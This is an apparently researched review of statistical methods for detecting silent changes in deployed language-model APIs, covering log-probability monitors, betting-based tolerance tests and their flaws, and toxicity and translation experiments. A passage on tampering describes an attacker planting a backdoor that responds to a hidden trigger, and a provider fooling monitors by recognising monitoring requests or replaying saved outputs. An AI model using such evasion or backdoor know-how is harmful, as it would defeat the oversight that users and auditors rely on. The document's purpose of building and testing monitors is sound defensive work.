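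Chauvin and colleagues, who built the most sensitive exact tests, used a nonzero tolerance when they monitored commercial models. They observed 189 endpoints hourly, for a combined 42.8 years. Over that time, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would have raised almost 19,000 false alarms even if no provider had changed anything.

Instead, they calculated the distance between two adjacent windows of 24 hourly replies. Each window covers a full day, so the daily rhythm of server load affects both. They raised an alarm only if the distance was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint and also exceeded 1.0. The first condition was meant to prevent constant alarms from endpoints with very variable outputs, and the second to filter out small shifts.

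The second condition is effectively a tolerance. A distance of 1.0 means the log probabilities of the listed tokens have moved by 1 on average, and a move of 1 multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7. The shift in the earlier worked example had a distance of 0.04, so the field monitor would not have flagged it. Chauvin and colleagues did not derive the limit from any effect on users, and they could not calculate the rule's false alarm rate or power because they did not know which changes were real.

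They suspected 37 changes under this rule, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Nine were on Fireworks AI's 14 endpoints and seven on Nebius AI's 36, while OpenAI's 19 had none. Thirty-four of the 37 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be especially stable. None of the four providers they contacted confirmed a change, although Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

One of the suspected changes was probably harmless. On an endpoint of the provider Chutes, the text of the most probable tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was a superficial change in the tokenizer, the component that converts between text and the numbered tokens a model works with. Their method matches tokens by name, so renaming them produces a large distance even if the model's calculations are unchanged. Raising the limit above 1.0 prevents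 alarms for small shifts, but a harmless change like this one can still trigger an alarm.

B3IT, the method based on prompts with nearly tied answers, also needed a cut-off. Its developers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, collecting three new answers a day to each of up to five prompts. With so few answers, the total variation distance from the reference answers is rarely zero, even when nothing has changed. If two tokens are exactly tied, the expected distance is then about 0.25. If the tie breaks and the model always returns the same token, the distance is 0.5. They therefore counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for an equal period. This rule filters out brief fluctuations but misses any change that a provider reverses within three days.

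They found changes on eight endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. In January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two more changes affected the same DeepSeek model on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had recently redirected that model to a newer version, and the researchers suggest that the other two providers may have done the same. They had no explanation for the remaining five. Eight changes in 23 days works out to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, but the endpoints and alarm rules differ too much from those of Chauvin and colleagues to compare sensitivity.

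### When any change matters

Cohen accepted tests of the nil hypothesis where any departure from chance would be meaningful, such as in laboratory experiments on clairvoyance. Predicting hidden cards even slightly better than chance would be remarkable. A promise that a model will not change is similar, because even a small change breaks it.

Providers make this kind of promise when they sell pinned versions, endpoints whose names refer to one fixed release, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) is about whether the configuration behind such a name is still the one that evaluators tested. The provider may regard it as the same model even if the configuration has drifted. OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), it also returns a "system fingerprint"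 with each reply to help users track changes. Log probability tracking found no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, so a pinned version can remain stable for months, at least by that alarm rule.

Chauvin and colleagues argue that any systematic change in outputs can affect reproducibility and "should thus be disclosed", whatever its cause. Suppose a researcher tests one set of instructions in March and another in April on the same endpoint. If the provider changes its software in between, the researcher may mistake the software's effect for that of the instructions. A shift of half a percentage point might not matter to most users, but it would matter in a study of an effect that small. Neither the provider nor an outside monitor knows what every user is measuring, so neither can choose a tolerance that suits them all.

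Providers know when they change their systems and can easily publish a changelog, as Together AI does. An exact test lets users check whether that changelog is complete. Frequent changes could produce many notices about harmless updates, but users can ignore entries that don't concern them.

Tampering is another reason to set the tolerance at zero. An attacker might add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A tester who measures toxicity on ordinary prompts would probably see no difference. But adding a backdoor by training would normally also shift token probabilities on unrelated prompts, and an exact test can detect that shift even if the tester does not know what the attacker wanted.

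This protection is weaker when the provider is dishonest. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could recognise the monitoring requests and use the old model only for those, or save old log probabilities and return them. They argue that inconsistencies elsewhere could expose the deception and damage the provider's reputation. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* cites Cai and colleagues, who tested several methods against providers trying to evade them and concluded that software alone cannot reliably detect subtle substitutions.

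An exact alarm can also trigger a fuller evaluation. Chauvin and colleagues propose their method for this purpose, since it is cheap enough to run every hour. Running benchmarks continuously is much more expensive. DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, cost $5 a day and closed after 40 days. At the alarm rate Chauvin and colleagues observed, a company that depended on five endpoints would need about four extra evaluations a year. But that rate comes from an alarm rule that ignores small shifts. If every detectable difference triggered an evaluation, ordinary changes in server load could cause repeated evaluations, unless the provider had made its outputs repeatable.

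## How does a test with a nonzero tolerance work?

Chauvin and colleagues made their monitor ignore small shifts, but could not calculate how often it would raise a false alarm. Richter and colleagues designed a test that has a tolerance and still limits the false alarm rate. The tester can check the result after every prompt and stop as soon as there is enough evidence.

### Testing by betting

The test uses a method called testing by betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis as data arrive. The terms of the bets ensure that the gambler cannot expect to profit if the null hypothesis is true, so a large gain in wealth is evidence against it.

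Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and the gambler suspects that it favours heads. The gambler stakes a fifth of their current wealth on each toss, so heads multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and tails by 0.8. These factors are the betting scores. If the coin is fair, their average is 1. If it lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, the wealth grows to 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5.

A bolder gambler might stake half their wealth on each toss, which multiplies it by 1.5 after a win and by 0.5 after a loss. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the bolder gambler's average factor is 1.10, higher than the cautious gambler's 1.04, but the same 100 tosses leave the bolder gambler with only 0.03. Because the factors multiply, the long-run result depends on the average of their logarithms, called the expected log growth. This is about 0.020 per toss for the cautious gambler and −0.034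 for the bolder one. Wealth eventually exceeds any limit if the expected log growth stays at a fixed positive value, and shrinks towards zero if it stays at a fixed negative one.

The tester raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false alarm rate of 5%. Ville's inequality guarantees this rate. It states that if the average factor in each round is at most 1, whatever happened in earlier rounds, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting* (Ramdas, 2026) gives a short proof. If many gamblers each started with 1 and stopped on reaching 20, their average final wealth couldn't be more than 1, because no round is profitable on average. If more than 5% of them reached 20, those gamblers alone would push the average above 1.

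The word "ever" allows the tester to stop at any time. An ordinary test repeated after every batch raises too many false alarms. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, repeated permutation tests in this way on credit and census data, and the false alarm rate rose far above the intended level. Correcting for the repeated looks made the permutation tests slower than a betting test.

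Chugg and colleagues also describe what a tester can do if the budget runs out before the wealth reaches 1/α. The tester draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if the wealth is at least U/α. With α = 0.05, a final wealth of 12 leads to an alarm 60% of the time. The overall false alarm rate is still at most α, but the tester can do this only once and can't collect more data afterwards.

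### The neural net distance

The gambler compares two language models by betting on pairs of behaviour scores. Let b be the score of the baseline model's reply to a prompt and b′ the score of the updated model's reply. A small neural network, φ, converts each score into another number, and the gambler bets that φ(b) will be larger than φ(b′). If the updated model is more toxic, a suitable φ converts low toxicity scores into high numbers. The network can also respond to differences that leave the average score unchanged, such as more replies at both extremes.

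Richter and colleagues define the distance between the two behaviour distributions using the same networks. The neural net distance is the largest difference in average output that any network in a fixed class Φ can find:

D = sup E[φ(b) − φ(b′)], over all φ in Φ

Here "sup" (supremum) means the largest value, or the limit the values approach if no network attains a largest one. Distances of this form are called integral probability metrics, and the widely used Wasserstein distance is another example. The neural net distance can be zero between different distributions if no network in the class can distinguish them.

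*Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing* (Pandeva, Forré and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions on the class of networks. First, the output of every network must lie between −q and q, for some q below 1/2. The difference φ(b) − φ(b′) is then always above −1, so the factor 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) is positive and no single reply can reduce the gambler's wealth to zero. Second, if φ is in the class, then cφ must be too, for every c between −1 and 1. A negative c lets the gambler bet in the opposite direction, and a c close to zero makes the bet smaller.

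For yes/no scores, the network that finds the largest difference outputs q for one score and −q for the other, so the distance D is 2q times the absolute difference between the two rates. The examples below use q = 0.49, so update B (toxic rate 4.0%, baseline 2.0%) has a distance of 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, and the permitted shift of half a percentage point becomes ε = 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0049. A tester who chooses a different q has to rescale ε to keep the same permitted shift.

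### The betting score

For each prompt, the betting score is

S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

One can think of exp(ε) as the price of the bet. If the update is within the tolerance, no network in the class can find an average difference larger than D, and D is at most ε. The bet therefore returns at most 1 + ε on average. The exponential exp(ε) is never smaller than 1 + ε, so

E[S] ≤ (1 + D)/exp(ε) ≤ (1 + ε)/exp(ε) ≤ 1

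For ε = 0.05, the upper limit is 1.05/1.0513, or about 0.999. By Ville's inequality, the false alarm rate is therefore at most α. This derivation uses only the averages of φ(b) and φ(b′), so it holds even if the two models tend to give toxic replies to the same prompts.

The tester can change the network between rounds but must choose it before seeing the scores it will bet on. Once the earlier replies are known, the network is fixed and the next betting score has an average of at most 1, which is all that Ville's inequality requires. Richter and colleagues justify this step differently, by treating the current wealth and the next betting score as independent. The two are not quite independent, because the earlier replies that determined the wealth also trained the network.

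When ε is zero, exp(ε) is 1, so the betting score becomes 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′). This gives the earlier exact test of Pandeva and colleagues. Richter and colleagues added the division by exp(ε).

### A few rounds of the test

The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Send a new prompt to both models and score their replies.
2. Calculate the betting score with the current network, and multiply the wealth by it.
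3. If the wealth is at least 1/α, raise an alarm and stop.
4. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the pairs of scores collected so far.

The tester retrains the network φ to maximise the sum of log(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) over past pairs. The φ with the largest sum would have made the gambler's wealth grow fastest on those pairs. The tester can also process prompts in batches, using one network for the whole batch and multiplying the factors together.

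The following table shows four rounds with invented network outputs and ε = 0.05. The last column shows the wealth in the exact test with the same outputs.

| Round | φ(b) | φ(b′) | 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) | Betting score | Wealth | Wealth if ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 1.35 | 1.284 | 1.222 | 1.350 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.885 | 1.081 | 1.256 |
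| 4 | 0.25 | −0.30 | 1.55 | 1.474 | 1.593 | 1.946 |

In round 1, the untrained network gives zero for every score, so the gambler wins nothing but still pays for the bet. In rounds 2 and 4, φ(b) is well above φ(b′) and the wealth rises. In round 3, the guess is wrong and the wealth falls. With q = 0.49, no round can multiply the wealth by more than 1.98, so the test needs at least five prompts to raise an alarm, even if the behaviour has changed completely.

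### Shifts above the tolerance that the test misses

Richter and colleagues state that their test will raise an alarm for any shift above ε, given enough prompts. Their argument depends on Proposition 2 in the paper's appendix, which is true in only one direction. The proposition is that D is above ε exactly when some network in the class has positive expected log growth after the division by exp(ε). If the expected log growth is positive, D must be above ε, because the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average. But D can also be above ε when no network has positive expected log growth.

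Pandeva and colleagues proved that both directions hold with zero tolerance. Suppose the average difference in φ is m and the average squared difference is v. If the gambler multiplies the network's output by c, the expected log growth is roughly cm − c²v/2. For a small enough c, the first term is larger and the gambler's wealth grows. The cautious coin gambler succeeded for the same reason.

With a nonzero tolerance ε, the logarithm of the betting score is log(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) − ε, so each round subtracts ε from the logarithm of the gambler's wealth. A smaller bet reduces the risk but not this deduction. Before the deduction, the best achievable growth is about m²/(2v), and wealth grows only if this exceeds ε. The appendix presents Proposition 2 as a simple corollary of the result for zero tolerance, but that result shows only that growth before the deduction can be above zero, not that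 it can be above ε.

The problem shows up in a calculation that uses only the paper's definitions. Suppose the scores are yes/no, the two models' scores are independent of each other, the baseline rate is 55%, the updated rate is 45%, and ε = 0.05. The distance is 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098, almost twice the tolerance. Let d = φ(1) − φ(0), which is the size of the bet:

| Baseline score, updated score | Probability | Factor before dividing by exp(ε) |
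|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 | 1 + d |
| 0, 1 | 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 | 1 − d |
| Equal | 0.4950 | 1 |

The network that attains the distance has d = 0.98. Its average betting score is 1.098/1.0513, or about 1.04, so the gambler's average wealth grows by about 4% per prompt. But each loss leaves the gambler with about 2% of their previous wealth, and the expected log growth is −0.64. Like the bolder coin gambler, this one almost always goes broke, and the average is high because of a few extremely lucky runs.

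The best bet is d = 0.198, with an expected log growth of 0.3025 × log(1.198) + 0.2025 × log(0.802) ≈ 0.010. Subtracting 0.05 leaves −0.040, so a typical gambler has less than 2% of the starting wealth after 100 prompts. A lucky early run could still trigger an alarm, but collecting more prompts doesn't make an alarm certain.

A larger network would not help. Ramdas proves that no betting test of exact equality can have an expected log growth above 2JS(P, Q) per pair of observations. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how easily one can tell which of two distributions a single observation came from. For rates of 55% and 45%, this limit is also about 0.010, far below the 0.05 that the gambler has to pay.

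With ε = 0.05 and two rates equally far from 50%, wealth starts to grow only when D is about 0.22, which means rates of roughly 61% and 39%. A smaller tolerance lowers the D required but makes it larger relative to ε. At ε = 0.01, D has to be about 0.10, and at ε = 0.0025 about 0.05, which is twenty times the tolerance. This is because log growth depends roughly on the square of the shift, while the deduction for the tolerance is ε itself.

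The test can also miss update B from the running example. If the models' scores are independent, the best log growth for toxic rates of 2.0% and 4.0% is about 0.0035 per prompt, but the test deducts 0.0049 per prompt. The wealth therefore shrinks, even though the shift is four times the permitted half percentage point. It would start to grow only if the update's toxic rate reached almost 4.5%.

The paper's consistency theorem (a guarantee that the test eventually detects every shift above the tolerance) does not rule out these cases. It assumes that, for every shift above ε, the trained network's log growth after subtracting ε eventually stays above a small positive amount that shrinks as data accumulate. Pandeva and colleagues correctly call a similar condition for the exact test "very mild". With a nonzero tolerance, however, no training method can meet the condition for rates of 55% and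 45%, because every network in the class has negative growth, so the theorem is valid but does not apply. This does not affect the false alarm rate, which depends only on the average betting score under the null hypothesis.

The gap can be smaller if the two models' scores are correlated. If every prompt that scores 1 with the updated model also scores 1 with the baseline model, the pair (0, 1) never occurs. With rates of 55% and 45%, the best log growth is then 0.1 × log(1.98), or about 0.068. D is still 0.098, but the test works because the log growth is more than 0.05. Sending both models the same prompts therefore helps when some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a high score. But the proofs in the appendix are for independent scores, and the proposition is false for those.

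The experiments in the paper were unlikely to reveal the problem because of how Richter and colleagues estimated distances. Instead of searching for the largest average difference, they took the geometric mean of the betting scores in a batch, once with a network trained on a single batch and once with a network trained on almost all the data, and averaged the two results. A geometric mean reflects log growth. For rates of 55% and 45%, it is about 1.010 with a well-trained network. The paper reports distances as small as 0.0038, so the researchers evidently subtracted 1, although the printed formula omits this step. Their method would therefore estimate the distance here as 0.010 instead of 0.098. A tester who chooses ε from such estimates has in effect set a limit on log growth, and the test can detect shifts above that limit.

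### Making the price depend on the stake

The problem disappears if a smaller bet also costs less. Consider the betting score

S = 1 + λ(φ(b) − φ(b′) − ε)

where λ is a positive number that sets the stake. The gambler now pays λε instead of a fixed amount. If the update is within the tolerance, the average of φ(b) − φ(b′) is at most ε, so the average betting score is at most 1 and Ville's inequality applies as before. If φ finds an average difference m that is larger than ε, the expected log growth is roughly λ(m − ε) − λ²w/2, where w is the average of the squared value of φ(b) − φ(b′) − ε. This is positive for a small enough λ. The score also has to stay positive, which with q = 0.49 and ε = 0.05 requires λ to be below about 0.97.

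For rates of 55% and 45%, the best stake with the network that attains D is λ = 0.10, which gives an expected log growth of 0.0024 per prompt. To reach a wealth of 20, the gambler needs a total log growth of log(20), about 3.0, which takes about 1,240 prompts. The next table compares the three betting scores, assuming the gambler uses the best network and stake from the start.

| Betting score | 55% and 45%, ε = 0.05: log growth | Prompts to alarm | Update B, ε = 0.0049: log growth | Prompts to alarm |
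|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test | 0.0100 | 300 | 0.0035 | 860 |
| Division by exp(ε) | −0.0400 | no reliable alarm | −0.0014 | no reliable alarm |
| Price proportional to stake | 0.0024 | 1,240 | 0.0020 | 1,510 |

A tester who adopts the new score also has to change how the network is trained. Richter and colleagues' training objective produces a network with d = 0.198 for rates of 55% and 45%. That network's average difference is 0.0198, which is less than ε, so a gambler using it would lose money at any positive stake. Training φ and λ together to maximise the average of log(1 + λ(φ(b) − φ(b′) − ε)) avoids this. The gambler would still need extra prompts while the network is learning.

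Statisticians had already used all the parts of this repair. In *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021), the betting score for an exact test is 1 + λ(g(x) − g(y)), where λ is a separate stake. Pandeva and colleagues dropped λ because a network that can scale its own outputs makes it unnecessary. Dropping it is harmless with zero tolerance, but with a nonzero tolerance it removes the means of reducing the penalty for the tolerance. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) uses a stake to test whether a bounded quantity has a given mean. The repaired score applies the same idea to φ(b) − φ(b′), with ε as the mean.

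In 2023, Chugg and colleagues published an almost identical tolerance test for whether a model's average output differs between two groups of people by more than ε. They divide the starting wealth between two gamblers. One bets that the first group's average is higher by more than ε, and the other bets that the second group's is. The tester raises an alarm if either gambler multiplies their stake by 2/α. Chugg and colleagues prove that if the true difference is Δ, the expected number of observations is at most of the order of 1/(Δ − ε)², apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving Δ − ε therefore roughly quadruples the data needed.

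The guarantee holds only if λ is kept at zero or above. The printed formulas allow some negative values, because the score stays positive for them. But a negative λ means betting that the difference is smaller than ε, which is profitable when the null hypothesis is true. If the two groups were treated exactly alike, the gambler would learn to make this bet and eventually trigger a false alarm.

The tester doesn't need to know the best λ in advance, because they can adjust the bets as data arrive. *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan, 2025) gives a condition for such a method to achieve the best possible long-run growth, in problems that include testing a bounded mean. The method achieves it if the gap between its log wealth and that of the best strategy in hindsight grows more slowly than the number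 of observations.

The repaired test is also close to the fastest possible in this example. *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls* (Shekhar, 2025) cites a lower limit on the expected number of observations for any test that controls the false alarm rate at every stopping time and eventually detects the shift. The limit is log(1/α) divided by the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and any distribution the null hypothesis allows. This divergence measures how fast evidence accumulates against a wrong distribution. For rates of 55% and 45%, the closest rates the null hypothesis allows are about 52.6% and 47.4%. The divergence is then 0.0024 and the limit is about 1,240 prompts, the same as for the repaired test to the nearest ten.

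### Tests that compare likelihoods

A sequential test can also build in a tolerance by comparing how well different hypotheses predict the data. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes a general method called universal inference. Before each observation, the tester predicts its distribution from earlier data. The evidence is the probability of all the observations so far under these predictions, divided by their highest probability under any distribution in the null hypothesis. For yes/no scores, the denominator would use the best-fitting pair of rates that differ by no more than the tolerance. Shekhar proves that if the scores can take only finitely many values, a test of this kind approaches the lower limit as α gets smaller.

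The older generalised likelihood ratio instead uses whichever alternative best fits the data already collected. This exaggerates the evidence for a change, so the tester has to correct the alarm threshold. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) uses such a ratio to test whether a model's unfairness exceeds a regulatory tolerance. In its experiments, the auditor often ran out of queries before reaching a conclusion about models close to the tolerance.

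*Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (Choi, 2026) presents a simpler test for when the baseline distribution is already known. The tester chooses two distributions in advance, one at the largest acceptable shift and one at a larger shift that would justify action. After each observation, the tester multiplies the wealth by the observation's probability under the second distribution divided by its probability under the first.

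In the running example, suppose the tester knows that the baseline toxic rate is 2.0% and worries only about increases. The tolerated rate is 2.5%, and the tester chooses 4.0% as the rate that would justify action. Each toxic reply then multiplies the wealth by 0.040/0.025 = 1.6, and each non-toxic reply multiplies it by 0.960/0.975, or about 0.985. Update B would trigger an alarm after about 765 prompts. This is about half as many as the repaired test needs, partly because the tester doesn't have to estimate the baseline rate.

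This test also misses some shifts above the tolerance, as Choi says. In the example, the wealth grows only if the true toxic rate is above about 3.2%. An update with a rate of 3.0% is outside the tolerance, but its replies fit the 2.5% distribution better than the 4.0% one. The tester can narrow the range of missed shifts by choosing a lower rate for action. At 3.0% instead of 4.0%, the wealth grows if the true rate is above about 2.7%, but update B takes about 1,270 prompts to detect.

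Choi proves that the false alarm rate is at most α for all shifts within the tolerance, provided that the scores belong to a regular one-parameter exponential family. Such a family contains all the distributions obtained by varying a single parameter in a certain way, such as bell curves with the same width and different means. Yes/no scores always meet this condition, because only their rate can vary. Toxicity scores between 0 and 1 don't follow a bell curve, and an update could change their spread as well as their mean. Choi shows that the guarantee for a related test, which looks for a shift in the mean, can fail if the spread increases. The repaired score requires only that φ has bounded outputs.

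## What did experiments find at zero and at nonzero tolerance?

Richter and colleagues tried their betting test on toxicity and translation, at zero tolerance and at a range of nonzero tolerances. All the language models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and most have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Zero tolerance: models that lost their safety training

The experiments with the exact test used three models that refuse many harmful requests: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Gemma 1.1 7B. To undo the safety training, the researchers fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 50,000 instructions paired with unsafe answers, keeping ten checkpoints (saved versions) of each. The original models and the checkpoints then continued prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, and Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity. Later checkpoints generally produced more toxic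 text, except for Mistral's.

Each checkpoint was tested against its baseline 48 times, using up to 2,000 prompts per run and a false alarm rate of 5%. The further a checkpoint was from the baseline, the fewer prompts the test needed. Even for the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the baseline, the test raised an alarm in almost 80% of the runs.

"Closest" here refers to the Wasserstein distance, the average amount scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Richter and colleagues report a distance of 0.001 for the closest Llama 3 checkpoint and 0.031 to 0.045 for the rest. The averages of two distributions can't differ by more than this distance, so the closest checkpoint's average toxicity was within about 0.001 of the baseline's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A difference that small would be very hard to detect with 2,000 prompts, so the betting network probably detected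 a change in the shape of the distribution instead.

When the researchers made the scoring function less reliable by adding random noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually reached the same detection rates.

The experiments measured false alarms by comparing each baseline model with itself, using two sets of replies generated with different random seeds. In 24 runs per model with up to 4,000 prompts each, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. The same check on the ten Llama 3 checkpoints gave 2 false alarms in 240 runs, while a rate of 5% would allow about 12. Both came from one checkpoint, which had a false alarm rate of 8%. The test is therefore more conservative than necessary, at least in runs of this length.

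They also compared their test with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard exact test based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is designed for a single use on a sample of fixed size. They instead repeated it after every 25 prompts on all the data so far, which meant up to 160 tests per run:

| Model | False alarms, betting test | False alarms, repeated Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
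|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0% | 8.3% |

Richter and colleagues conclude that repeated testing inflated the false alarm rate for two of the three models. The evidence is thin, because 8.3% of 24 runs is only two alarms. Over all 72 runs, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised four false alarms, and a test with a true rate of 5% would raise 3.6 on average. Chugg and colleagues did show, using permutation tests, that repeated testing can inflate the rate. The effect may have been hidden here because both sets of replies answered the same prompts, which tends to make the two samples more alike than the independent samples the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes. The comparison covers only false alarms, so it doesn't show which test would detect a real change sooner.

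### Nonzero tolerance: toxicity after unrelated training

The next experiment simulated an outside auditor checking whether training on unrelated tasks had made a model more toxic. The researchers fine-tuned five versions of Llama 3 8B, each on three randomly chosen kinds of task from the large Super-NaturalInstructions collection. One, for example, learned to execute programs, label parts of speech and solve maths problems. For reference, they added an "uncensored" Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned to refuse less often.

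The unrelated training made the models more toxic on average. To the researchers' surprise, the version trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences was the most toxic, ahead of the uncensored model. It had also moved furthest from the baseline. The researchers do not explain why. Stereotype detection may have exposed the model to offensive sentences, in which case its training was more closely related to toxicity than intended. The uncensored model had also received only 200 training steps, compared with 2,048 for each of the others.

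They then tested the five versions with tolerances from 0.0038 to 0.076. The lower value is the estimated distance between Llama 3 at its usual settings and the same model with a higher temperature, longer replies and a narrower choice of tokens. The higher value is the estimated distance to the uncensored model. At each tolerance, they ran the test 24 times on each version with up to 4,000 prompts.

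At the lowest tolerances, every run flagged every version. As the tolerance rose, the detection rate for each version fell, and it was close to zero once the tolerance exceeded that version's estimated distance. At a tolerance of 0.0038, the test needed fewer prompts to detect versions whose behaviour had changed more. A tolerance test should give these results, but how much they prove depends on the estimated distances.

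### How the distances were estimated

The estimated distances come from geometric means of betting scores, not from a search for the largest average difference. Richter and colleagues give this formula:

D̂ = ½ (E[S₁^(1/b)] + E[S_(T−1)^(1/b)])

Here b is the number of prompts in a batch and T is the number of batches in a full test. S₁ is the product of the betting scores in a new batch after the network has trained on one batch, and S_(T−1) is the same product after it has trained on T − 1 batches.

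They had two practical reasons for not training a network on as much data as possible. It would take many expensive queries, and a tolerance based on a fully trained network would make short tests less powerful, because the network in a real test has much less data to learn from. Their estimate is meant to represent the average distance a network might reach during the test, and they acknowledge that it is biased.

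This may be why the detection rates fell where they did. The estimate (minus 1) is roughly the expected log growth, which has to exceed ε for the wealth to grow. Alarms should therefore stop when ε reaches the estimate, even if the distance as defined is much larger. To reach a wealth of 20 within 4,000 prompts, the log growth has to exceed ε by only (ln 20)/4,000, or about 0.00075, per prompt, so the cut-off should be just below the estimate.

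In the earlier example with rates of 55% and 45%, alarms would become rare once ε was above roughly 0.009. A chart of detection rates against the estimated distance would look almost perfect, although the test would be missing a shift about ten times the tolerance. This explanation is an inference from the formulas, and checking it would require estimating the largest average difference directly and plotting the same detection rates against that.

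One version, the model trained on gender classification, common-sense classification and translation, raised more alarms than it should have given its estimated distance. At two tolerances above that distance, the test flagged it in 3 of 24 runs (12.5%). The researchers put the probability of this at no more than 8.6%, but that is the probability of exactly three false alarms at a rate of 5%. The probability of three or more is about 11.6%, and such a result is not surprising with five versions and many tolerances. The alarms may also have been correct. The estimate averages a barely trained network with a well-trained one, so the network at the end of a test can detect a larger difference than the estimate suggests.

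The estimated distance also depended on the amount of data. For two of the three Llama 3 checkpoints examined, it kept rising until the researchers had used all of RealToxicityPrompts. They suggest that the network may have been too small to capture all the differences. If an auditor estimates ε from an acceptable variant of the model using a few thousand prompts, the value may therefore be too low, and a much longer test could eventually flag that same variant.

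### Nonzero tolerance: translation

In the translation experiment, an imaginary developer wants an alarm only if translation changes by more than it would with a different style of prompt. The researchers therefore set the tolerance to the estimated distance between Llama 3 with a simple prompt and Llama 3 with a few-shot prompt, which includes worked examples. They scored behaviour with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation, here from 0 to 1. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23, a multilingual model. The smaller pair was an easy case because Aya-23 is not an update of Llama 3.

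| | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, simple prompt | 0.168 (8B) | 0.079 (70B) |
| Llama 3, few-shot prompt | 0.177 (8B) | 0.121 (70B) |
| Aya-23, mean BLEU | 0.297 (8B) | 0.123 (35B) |
| Tolerance | 0.0072 | 0.0604 |
| Result | alarm in nearly all of 32 runs after about 100 prompts | no alarm in 10 runs of up to 600 prompts |

With the smaller models, the test flagged Aya-23 even though it translates better, because the distance doesn't distinguish improvement from deterioration. With the larger models, Aya-23 improved on the simple-prompt score by 55%, but the test did not flag it. Few-shot prompting had improved the score by almost as much, so the tolerance was about as large as the change being tested. Richter and colleagues suggest that prompting may have a stronger effect on larger models, or that Aya-23-35B's smaller size cancelled out the benefit of its multilingual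 training.

Formatting may be part of the explanation. With the simple prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 got less than half the score of the 8-billion-parameter one, although on a smaller set of prompts. The researchers noticed that Llama 3 models sometimes misread the instructions or added unnecessary English text, which can lower BLEU even when the translation is good. Worked examples would show the model what format to use, so the tolerance of 0.0604 may mostly reflect a change in format rather than in translation skill.

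The lack of an alarm also doesn't show that Aya-23-35B was within the tolerance, because the test would have raised an alarm within 600 prompts only if the log growth had exceeded the tolerance by about 0.005 per prompt.

### Later trials on newer models

No one appears to have published a replication of these experiments, or a trial of the same tolerance test on newer language models. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a betting scheme that learns what to bet on. The scheme detected changes sooner than monitors with a fixed measure in experiments on three streams of text or images, including data from an AI system for writing clinical notes. But its null hypothesis is that nothing has changed, so its tolerance is zero. Choi found that a likelihood test with a tolerance kept false alarms below α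 and often detected shifts well beyond the tolerance, but the test's statistical model was a bell curve.

Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, built a tolerance around harmless rewordings of a prompt. They asked Llama 3 8B two nearly identical questions about whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. It answered yes 87.0% of the time to one and 94.8% to the other. With 168,700 replies to each, an exact test gave a p-value of practically zero. Their own test first collects answers to many harmless rewordings, then flags a new question only if its share of yes answers is far from that of every rewording. The test compares prompts, not versions of a model.

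Most of the recent trials with a nonzero tolerance are equivalence tests. In the usual procedure, a change passes if the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely within the tolerance.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, used this procedure to test inference optimizations on Qwen2.5-7B. Claude Sonnet 5 rated replies to 220 prompts from 1 to 7, and Kaplan chose a tolerance of 0.3 points before the experiment. Quantization to 4 bits passed. Quantization to 3 bits failed, as did two versions of early exit, which skips some of the model's layers. Quantization to 3 bits lowered ratings by 0.1 points on simple arithmetic problems, 0.5 on English prose and 1.1 on multi-step maths, so a test that used only the arithmetic problems would have measured a loss well within the tolerance.

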